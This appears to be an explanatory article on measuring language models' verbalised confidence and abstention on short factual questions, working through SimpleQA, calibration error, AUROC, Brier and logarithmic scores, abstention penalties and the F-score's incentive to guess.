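# Verbalised confidence and abstention as measures of uncertainty in short-form question answering, and their limits

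## What is asked of the model and how its confidence is read

Many people now look up facts with language models, which are programs that produce text. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for a signal of how likely an answer is to be right, either in the text or in the numbers the model computes to produce it. Ordinary users see only the text, such as "I am 90% sure", "probably" or "I don't know". A probability or phrase that a model writes to say how sure it is of its own answer is called verbalised confidence, and declining to answer is called abstention.

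Studies of verbalised confidence and abstention mostly use short-form question answering, meaning factual questions with one short answer that a marker can grade as right or wrong. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. The question comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 such questions, which is described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

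### Why the questions have one answer

Checking a stated confidence of 70% requires knowing whether the answer was right. This is easy for the Rosenblatt question, where a correct reply must name Sugeno. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" is harder to mark because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, so Wei and colleagues had their question writers specify "which city" or "which company". Such specific questions also make marking easier to automate. Another language model compares each reply with the reference answer, and the researchers disagreed with two of the 300 verdicts they read.

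*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original SimpleQA, gives another reason to use short factual questions. When the model answers them without search tools, it can draw only on what it has stored, so a poor search result cannot be why it gives its confidence as "40%".

### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Raising a setting called temperature makes the choice more random. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token.

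The model first learns its probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a huge body of human writing. Developers then tune it on human feedback, rewarding the kinds of reply that people prefer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that this tuning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earned the most reward. A tuned model's raw probabilities can therefore look much too certain.

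The token probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts. For an answer of T tokens, the definition that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give comes to

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and all the tokens that precede it. In an invented example, a model splits "Michio Sugeno" into four tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99, which gives a product of 0.51. Longer answers get lower products simply because they have more factors, so many researchers take the T-th root, here the fourth, which gives 0.84. The tester has to choose between these two quite different confidences for the same output.

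Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observe that the probability a model assigns to an answer applies to its wording rather than to the claim it makes. "Michio Sugeno", "Professor Sugeno" and "It went to Michio Sugeno" all make the same claim, so its probability is divided among them. A tester can sometimes add up the variants when the answer is a name, but a complicated claim has too many to list.

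### Five signals from one question

Testers have five main ways to get from the Rosenblatt question to a measure of confidence in the reply.

| Signal | What the tester sends | What the tester records | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The question | The probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Output probabilities |
| Verbalised confidence | The question, with a request for a confidence | The number or phrase, such as "85%" or "fairly sure" | Text only |
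| P(True) | The question, a proposed answer, and the options True and False | The probability of the option "True" | Output probabilities |
| Answer agreement | The question, many times over | The share of replies giving the most frequent answer | Text only |
| Abstention | The question, sometimes with permission to decline | Whether the reply commits to an answer | Text only |

**Verbalised confidence.** Wei and colleagues' prompt reads "Please provide your best guess and a confidence score between 0% to 100%". It also specifies a form with one field for the answer and one for the number, so that a program can extract both. Other designs request the answer and the confidence separately. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, first gets the answer and then asks for a rating, either from 0 to 100 or on a scale of ten labelled classes. These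 choices affect the result because verbalised confidence is sensitive to how the prompt is phrased.

Researchers must convert a confidence phrase into a number before they can score it. Lin and colleagues assigned five words to five equal bands of probability and used the midpoints, so "medium" counted as 0.5. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead takes its ranges from psycholinguistic studies of hedging words, which ties the numbers to ordinary usage. This difference may affect the model less than the reader. Lin and colleagues found that arbitrary names ("john", "sam") worked very slightly better as confidence labels than words like "lowest" and "highest", which suggests their trained model was using the words as codes.

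In **P(True)**, the tester gives the model's answer back to it to judge. The prompt from Kadavath and colleagues contains the question and the proposed answer, followed by "Is the proposed answer:", the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the words "The proposed answer is:". The tester then reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two options as the continuation. These probabilities are more informative than a written verdict, because a model that would write "True" for two answers may give that option a probability of 0.55 for one and 0.99 for the other. The method also avoids the problem of wording, because different forms of the same answer, such as "Professor Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno", can both score high. In a variant, the prompt first shows five answers the model has generated to the same question, which improved its judgement on short-answer tasks.

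**Answer agreement** is the share of repeated replies that give the most frequent answer. Wei and colleagues measured it by asking each question 100 times at temperature 1 and grouping identical answers. If 83 of the 100 replies are "Michio Sugeno", agreement is 0.83. Sampling at temperature 1 draws answers in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so for a model that answers directly, this method estimates those probabilities without direct access to them. However, it requires 100 queries instead of one, and a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it with high agreement.

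SimpleQA classes a reply as an abstention, or "not attempted", if it neither gives the correct answer nor contradicts it, as with "I don't know". A reply that names the wrong person counts as an error even if it adds "but I am not sure".

Abstention carries much less information than a numerical confidence rating, because it shows only whether the model's confidence fell below some unseen cut-off. These cut-offs vary a great deal. Kumaran tested four models on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, and their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 72%, although their accuracy ranged only from 54% to 65%. Ordinary abstention also leaves no record of the answer the model would have given, so Kumaran runs the task in two stages. The model first answers and rates its confidence, with no mention of declining. It then sees its answer again and chooses whether to pass it to a (fictitious) user or replace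 it with "I don't know". A marker can therefore grade the answer behind every abstention.

### What outsiders can read

The "access" column matters more than it used to. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an API option that returns the log probability of each output token. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove that option from any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its compatibility guide, lists the corresponding field as always empty for Claude models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini, but a developer has since reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

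So for several leading models, testers can see only the text. To compare what a model writes with the probabilities it computes, they have to use older models or models whose weights are public.

### The two papers of 2022

Lin and colleagues gave the field much of its vocabulary. They distinguished verbalised probability from the "answer logit" (the token probability of the answer) and the "indirect logit" (the log probability of the word "True" placed after the answer). The indirect logit is close to P(True), except that they trained the model to produce it.

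They measured how often OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly answered each type of arithmetic question, then trained it to write that rate as its confidence. The roughly 10,000 training examples all involved addition or subtraction. They then tested the model on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. Stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms; lower is better), against 37.4 for the answer logit and 33.7 for the indirect logit. On multiplication and division the order reversed, with stated confidence at 15.5, the answer logit at 10.4 and the indirect logit at 11.7. A constant confidence, set using the training questions, scored 15.3 on this second test, about the same as stated confidence. The paper showed that a model can learn to put a useful confidence into words, at least for arithmetic.

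Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked mainly with pretrained models that had not been tuned on human feedback and had up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematical word problems and code. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) clustered near 50% and matched accuracy poorly, but adding examples fixed much of this.

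They also trained their models to output P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it produces an answer. The 52-billion-parameter model gave 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It gave 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although that training had included no such articles.

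### Holding uncertainty and reporting it

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a score for verbalised confidence mixes two questions: whether a model holds information about its own reliability, somewhere in the numbers it computes, and whether the confidence it writes down reflects that information. If a model writes "95%" beside a wrong name, it may have had no internal sign of error, or it may have had one that its stated confidence did not reflect.

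A P(IK) score that only tracked how hard a question is could be mistaken for self-knowledge. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of equal size with different pretraining data and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the second got right. The second model averaged 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only the first got right. P(IK) therefore depends partly on the particular model, but the difference is only about six percentage points.

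Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which studies activations, the internal numbers a model computes at each token, in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They focused on the line break just after the answer, before the model has to give a rating. When they copied the activations at that spot from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions produced no comparable shift. The model had apparently already assessed its answer by the line break, and later used that assessment to give its rating.

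Stated confidence can be very unreliable, however. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem in ordinary prose, where models without special instructions often wrote flat assertions even when they were very uncertain.

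The information inside the model may also be poor. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in verbalised confidence and 58% of the variation in a token-based measure. But the same activations could rank a right answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so even a perfect report of that state would be a weak guide to whether the answer is right. Stated confidence may also reflect something other than correctness. In Kumaran's two-stage task, it predicted whether the model would later keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

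Good calibration scores don't show that a model is reporting its internal state either. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate its internal states without misrepresenting them, but they concede that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Some researchers therefore now measure the match between a model's words and its internal state separately. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this match "faithful uncertainty" and defines internal uncertainty as how likely the model is to produce conflicting answers. By that standard, a model that names the same wrong laureate in 95 replies out of 100 and writes "95%" next to the name is reporting its uncertainty faithfully.

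## How confidence and abstention are scored

Suppose a model answers ten factual questions and states its confidence in each answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

The model is right six times out of ten. It is overconfident at both confidence levels, since its answers at 0.9 are right only 80% of the time and its answers at 0.6 only 40% of the time. The confidences are still useful, because a user who kept only the 0.9 answers would see one error instead of four.

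Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can be good at either without the other. Some metrics measure one and others combine both. Abstention scores also depend on the penalty for an error.

### Calibration error and the reliability diagram

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. With N answers in all and n_m of them in bin m, the formula that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give is

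$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

In the example each confidence level can be its own bin. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$$

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. This model has points at (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), both below the diagonal. Many diagrams include a histogram of the number of answers in each bin, which matters because accuracy measured on only three answers can be far off by chance.

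### Discrimination and AUROC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting as half.

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. In 12 of them, the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In 10, both have the same confidence. In the remaining 2, the wrong answer has 0.9 and the right one 0.6. So

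$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{12 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10}{24} = \frac{17}{24} \approx 0.71$$

A score of 1 would mean that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random confidences would give.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model's confidences were 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 0.6, its ECE would fall to zero but its AUROC would stay at 0.71.

### A perfectly calibrated model that flags nothing

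Suppose another model gives the same ten answers but assigns each a confidence of 0.6. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0, and its reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal. But all 24 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. A user who reads its output learns that about four of the ten answers are wrong but gets no help in finding them.

A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated even if its confidences don't indicate which answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that always predicting the overall accuracy on the dataset pushes ECE towards zero, and this requires no knowledge of any particular question. The arithmetic experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans also showed that constant confidences are stronger baselines than they sound.

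### The Brier score

Most people would prefer the model that says 0.9 and 0.6 to the one that always says 0.6, even though its ECE is worse. The Brier score, which the meteorological literature has used since 1950, agrees with them, though only just. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

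A right answer at 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer costs 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The total is

$$4(0.01) + 1(0.81) + 2(0.16) + 3(0.36) = 2.25$$

which gives a Brier score of 0.225. For the model that always says 0.6, the total is 6(0.16) + 4(0.36) = 2.40, for a score of 0.24. Lower is better, so the overconfident model wins by 0.015.

Splitting the score into two parts shows why the overconfident model wins. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) splits it into calibration and refinement for models that use a limited set of confidence values. Calibration is the average squared gap between each stated value and the accuracy at that value. Refinement is the average of a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy at each value, and it shrinks as the answers at each value get closer to all right or all wrong. For the overconfident model, calibration is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5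 × 0.04 = 0.025 and refinement is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.20. For the constant model, they are 0 and 0.24.

*Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the score more finely, into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the overall accuracy. In the example, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The overconfident model has a miscalibration of 0.025 and a discrimination of 0.04, so it scores 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. Both terms are zero for the constant model, which therefore scores 0.24.

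From the split, a tester can also work out how much correcting the stated confidences would improve the score. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4 would remove the whole miscalibration term and leave the discrimination term unchanged.

| Model (same ten answers) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| Always says 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Says 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

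Relabelling confidence scores can fix poor calibration if there are enough marked answers to learn the correction from. But if a model states 0.6 for every answer, relabelling gives them all the same new score, which still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. A proper rule is strictly proper if no other stated probability would do equally well. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that Brier recommended his score on the ground that nobody could game it.

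The proof takes one line. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The expected cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can change only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. In the example, answers given with a stated confidence of 0.6 are right 40% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. Stating 0.4 would reduce it to 0.24.

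Replacing the squared difference with the plain difference |q − y| removes this property. The expected penalty becomes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, so for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.32, while stating 1.0 gives 0.20. A model tuned on this score would learn to state 1.0 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong. The choice between the two scores matters most when developers use the score as a reward in training.

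Under ECE, a forecaster who honestly reports which answers are less likely to be correct also scores no better than one who reports the average accuracy for every answer. Both have an expected gap of zero on a large enough test.

The main strictly proper alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A wrong answer at 100% confidence scores 1 under the Brier score and infinity under the logarithmic score, and lower is better on both. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from solar flare forecasting. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but their logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587. Language models write "100%" fairly freely,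 so anyone who uses the logarithmic score on verbalised confidence has to decide first how to treat those replies, and that decision may well determine the ranking.

### How binning changes ECE

With two confidence levels, the obvious choice is one bin for each. In real data, token probabilities differ for almost every answer, so the tester has to group them, and the grouping changes the result.

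Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. If the model had written 0.3 instead of 0.6 on its weaker five answers, it would be overconfident by 0.1 on one group and underconfident by 0.1 on the other, for an ECE of 0.1. With all ten answers in one bin, however, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.6, so the ECE would be 0. Fifteen equal-width bins are a common choice, but *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that fifteen were too few for some of its combinations of model and dataset, so that ECE came out too low.

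Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If the original model's ten confidences are changed so that they all differ slightly, and each answer gets its own bin, accuracy in each bin is either 0 or 1 and ECE rises from 0.15 to about 0.39. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) makes the same point about splitting the Brier score. When every confidence is distinct and ungrouped, the miscalibration term equals the entire score, so the split provides no information.

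Small samples push ECE up even when the bins are sensible. Five answers can be 80% or 100% right but not 90%, so a group of five at 0.9 shows a gap of at least 0.1 however good the model is. A perfectly calibrated model that gave five answers at 0.9 and five at 0.6 would have an ECE of about 0.14 on average. The 0.15 in the example is therefore no evidence of miscalibration unless the ten answers stand in for thousands in the same proportions, and they are best read that way from here on. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) describes the resulting trade-off, in which more bins show the calibration curve in finer detail but leave fewer answers in each bin for estimating accuracy.

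Changing the number of bins can greatly alter a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams look as if they came from different forecasting systems.

Binning is a particular problem for verbalised confidence because models often give round numbers, which can fall on bin edges. With ten equal bins, 0.9 is on an edge, and a convention in the code determines whether it shares a bin with 0.85 or 0.95. Binning can also distort comparisons between signals. Wei and colleagues plotted stated confidence in 15 bins of equal width and answer agreement in 30 bins with equal numbers of answers. Each plot is fine by itself, but visible differences between them may partly reflect the binning.

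Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan instead derive the bins from the data. Their method starts with each distinct confidence as its own group, in ascending order. It merges any group that has lower accuracy than the group below it with that group, and continues until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Two testers with the same data then get the same diagram. The method assumes that higher confidence never means lower accuracy. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan find this natural for weather forecasts, but a tester might want to check it for a language model. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's results could deviate from it by chance. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a trained classifier that predicts correctness from the stated confidence, so the quality of its estimate depends on the classifier.

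A difference of a few hundredths in ECE between two models means little unless the study also reports the number of bins, how the tester placed them, and the number of answers.

### When abstaining pays

So far every question has received an answer. To score abstention, a tester has to say what an error costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

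$$p - L(1-p)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, and rearranging gives

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

A penalty L of 1 sets the threshold t at 0.5, a penalty of 3 sets it at 0.75, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 0.9. The penalty for a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t).

Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on the option to reject an input instead of classifying it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some exams have long used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

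The ten-question example has three sensible policies. Answering everything gets six right and four wrong, which scores 6 − 4L. Answering only the 0.9 group gets four right and one wrong, which scores 4 − L. Abstaining on every question scores 0.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answer all ten | Answer only the 0.9 group | Abstain throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **6** | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | **3** | 0 |
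| 3 | 0.75 | −6 | **1** | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −30 | −5 | **0** |

At L = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a model that acts on its stated confidence of 0.6 will answer the weaker group, and it scores 2. Those answers are right only 40% of the time, and the model would have scored 3 by abstaining on them, so miscalibration lowers its score by one point.

At L = 3, the same model makes the best choice. Its stated confidences of 0.6 and 0.9 fall below and above the threshold of 0.75, as do the true accuracies of 0.4 and 0.8. At L = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so if the stated confidence of 0.9 were accurate, answering and abstaining would have the same expected score. But the true accuracy of those answers is 0.8, so each loses a point on average (0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1), and abstaining on every question is best.

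Overconfidence therefore leads to worse decisions only when the threshold lies between the stated confidence and the real accuracy. For this model, those thresholds are from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9, which correspond to penalties from 2/3 to 1.5 and from 4 to 9. At any other threshold, it makes the same decisions as a perfectly calibrated model. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, in general, Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

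The model that always reports 0.6 confidence can only answer everything or nothing. At L = 3 it abstains on every question and scores 0, while the overconfident model scores 1. At L = 5 it still scores 0, but the overconfident model falls to −1 because it continues to answer its 0.9 group. Good calibration helps a model avoid answering when it should expect to lose points, but the model also needs discrimination to identify the questions worth answering.

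Plain accuracy sets L = 0, which makes the threshold zero, so any answer that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that abstains on its five weakest answers drops from 6 to 4. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes this the core of its argument that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing.

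In a true-or-false question, one of the two options always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a penalty of 1 or less for a wrong answer never makes abstention worthwhile. For a question such as who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, a model's best guess may have only a 5% chance of being right, so even a small penalty can make abstention worthwhile.

### Credit for abstaining

The scoring rule can be easier to explain to people or models as partial credit for abstaining than as a penalty for wrong answers. In this version, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the model should answer when p > t. With t = 0.75, it should answer if it is more than 75% sure.

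It is the same test on another scale. Subtract t from all three scores and divide by 1 − t:

$$(1,\; t,\; 0) \;\longrightarrow\; \left(1,\; 0,\; -\frac{t}{1-t}\right) = (1,\; 0,\; -L)$$

The same rescaling applies to every score, so policies tested on the same questions keep their order. At t = 0.75, answering all ten questions scores 6, answering the 0.9 group and abstaining on the rest scores 4 + 5 × 0.75 = 7.75, and abstaining throughout scores 7.5. Subtracting 7.5 and dividing by 0.25 gives −6, 1 and 0, as in the table. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the score after the subtraction but before the division, which gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

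The scales can leave very different impressions, though. With t = 0.9, a model that declines every question earns 0.9 out of a possible 1, which sounds excellent, and on the penalty scale it earns 0. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports both, and gives a formula that makes the credit scale easier to read. The gain over always abstaining is

$$\text{share of questions answered} \times (\text{accuracy on those} - t)$$

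For the 0.9 group at t = 0.75, that is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.75) = 0.025 per question, or 0.25 over ten questions, which matches 7.75 − 7.5.

An error in converting a confidence threshold into a penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula, t/(1 − t) for a threshold t, gives 3, the figure in their 2026 paper. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds, so a model that was 70% sure should answer, even though it falls below the stated threshold of 0.75.

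Both papers recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, which the 2026 paper calls an open rubric. Otherwise, the model isn't told whether a wrong guess loses no points or nine.

### The Brier score as an average over penalties

Confidence scores and abstention scores are closely related. On the credit scale, a model does best in hindsight if it gives all its right answers and withholds all its wrong ones. Compared with that ideal, it loses t for each wrong answer it gives, because abstaining would have earned t, and 1 − t for each right answer it withholds, because it earns t instead of 1.

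Dimitriadis and colleagues call twice this loss the elementary score at threshold t. Its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, equally weighted, is exactly the Brier score. In the example, the model answers everything at thresholds below 0.6, and its four errors contribute 0.144. Between 0.6 and 0.9 it gives one wrong answer and withholds two right ones, which adds 0.075. Above 0.9 it withholds six right answers, which adds only 0.006 because the loss on each is so small. The sum is 0.225, which is the model's Brier score.

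The Brier score therefore measures how well the stated confidences would guide the choice between answering and abstaining for someone who does not know what the penalty will be and treats every threshold as equally likely. A hospital that would tolerate only a 5% chance of error cares about thresholds near 0.95, so most of the Brier score reflects decisions it will never face. Other proper scoring rules weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score puts much more weight on thresholds close to 0 and 1, which is why it penalises false certainty so heavily.

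### The flaw in the F-score

SimpleQA's creators wanted one number that would reward both answering and being right. Wei and colleagues took two percentages, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct, and combined them in their harmonic mean, known as an F-score. With c right answers, this simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{\text{attempted} + \text{total}}$$

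In the example, answering only the 0.9 group produces one error and gives F = 8/15 ≈ 0.53, while answering everything produces four errors and gives a higher F of 12/20 = 0.60. The penalty score at L = 1 ranks the two policies the other way, with 3 for answering only the 0.9 group and 2 for answering everything.

To find out when a guess raises F, suppose a model is about to abstain on a question and considers guessing, with probability p of being right. The total stays the same, attempted answers go up by one, and the expected number of right answers goes up by p. The guess raises expected F if

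$$\frac{2(c+p)}{\text{attempted}+\text{total}+1} > \frac{2c}{\text{attempted}+\text{total}}$$

Cross-multiplying and cancelling leaves

$$p > \frac{c}{\text{attempted}+\text{total}} = \frac{F}{2}$$

The threshold for answering is half the model's current F-score. In the example it is 0.27, so an answer with a 40% chance of being right exceeds it. Since F can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5.

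The worse a model is, the lower the chance of being right a guess needs to raise its F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.10 gains from any guess with more than a 5% chance of being right, so the F-score rewards guessing most in the weakest models. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones scores best by answering every question.

Wei and colleagues knew about the problem and credit Adam Kalai with pointing it out. Their appendix understates it, showing only that guessing improves the score when the chance of being right is above one half. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) had already proved a sharper result for the ordinary F1 score used for classifiers. They showed that, with calibrated probabilities, the best cut-off is half the best achievable F1. They also noted that the right decision on one item therefore depends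 on the other items in the batch. On SimpleQA, a model might do best to answer a question in a hard test and decline the identical question in an easy one, even though the harm to a real user from a wrong answer or an abstention doesn't depend on the other questions in the test.

A comparison from Wei and colleagues shows that models with very different error rates can have nearly the same F-score. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 19% of all questions right, and 80% of those it attempts, has roughly the same score. The first model is wrong on 70% of the questions and the second on about 5%. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, they would average −0.40 and +0.14 points per question. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty as an alternative that avoids the F-score's loophole. They give L = 9 as an illustration but concede that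 the choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

### Coverage and the risk-coverage curve

Testers who would rather not pick a penalty can use a risk-coverage curve to show results for the whole range of confidence cut-offs. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, testers rank the answers by confidence, keep only the most confident ones, then lower the cut-off step by step and plot the risk at each level of coverage. The definitions in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) apply to any confidence signal.

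The overconfident model's risk is 20% at 50% coverage, where only the answers given with 0.9 confidence are kept, and 40% at full coverage. The constant model gives every answer the same confidence, so its expected risk is 40% at every coverage.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. On ten questions, it is the average of the error rates after one answer, two answers and so on up to ten. For the overconfident model, the expected error rate is 0.20 after each of the first five answers, then rises to 0.27, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40, which gives an average of 0.27. The constant model's AURC is 0.40, the same as its overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the overall error rate as its baseline for random ordering.

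Those figures average over all the ways of ordering tied answers, because using a single arbitrary order can distort the result. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one program for computing AURC did this, taking tied answers one at a time. In the example, the area is 0.15 if the right answers in each tied group come first and 0.44 if the wrong ones do, which is worse than the model that flags nothing. Verbalised confidence produces many ties, since a model may write "95%" beside hundreds of answers, so testers using AURC on it should treat each tied group as a block.

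AURC also combines discrimination with accuracy, so a model that is wrong on 5% of questions and assigns confidence at random has an expected area of 0.05, far better than the 0.27 above. A common correction subtracts the area that perfect ranking would give, which is about 0.11 for six right answers and four wrong ones. But *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) cites several studies that found the corrected figure still depends on overall accuracy.

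For someone setting up a system, a single point on the curve is often more useful than the area under it. They can choose the highest error rate they will tolerate and read off how many questions the model can answer within that limit. With a limit of 20%, the overconfident model can answer half the questions, while the constant model can't reliably answer any.

### What each metric hides

ECE does not measure how accurate the answers are. In two extreme cases given by Kalai and colleagues, a model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right. ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. An underconfident model that stated 0.7 and 0.2 on the two groups in the example would have the same ECE of 0.15 as the overconfident one, but at L = 1 it would decline the weaker group and score the full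 3 points.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model wrote 0.99 and 0.98 in place of 0.9 and 0.6, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but it would answer all ten questions at L = 9 and lose 30 points. Anyone who plans to use the confidences with a fixed cut-off, or to show them to users as percentages, needs a calibration measure as well.

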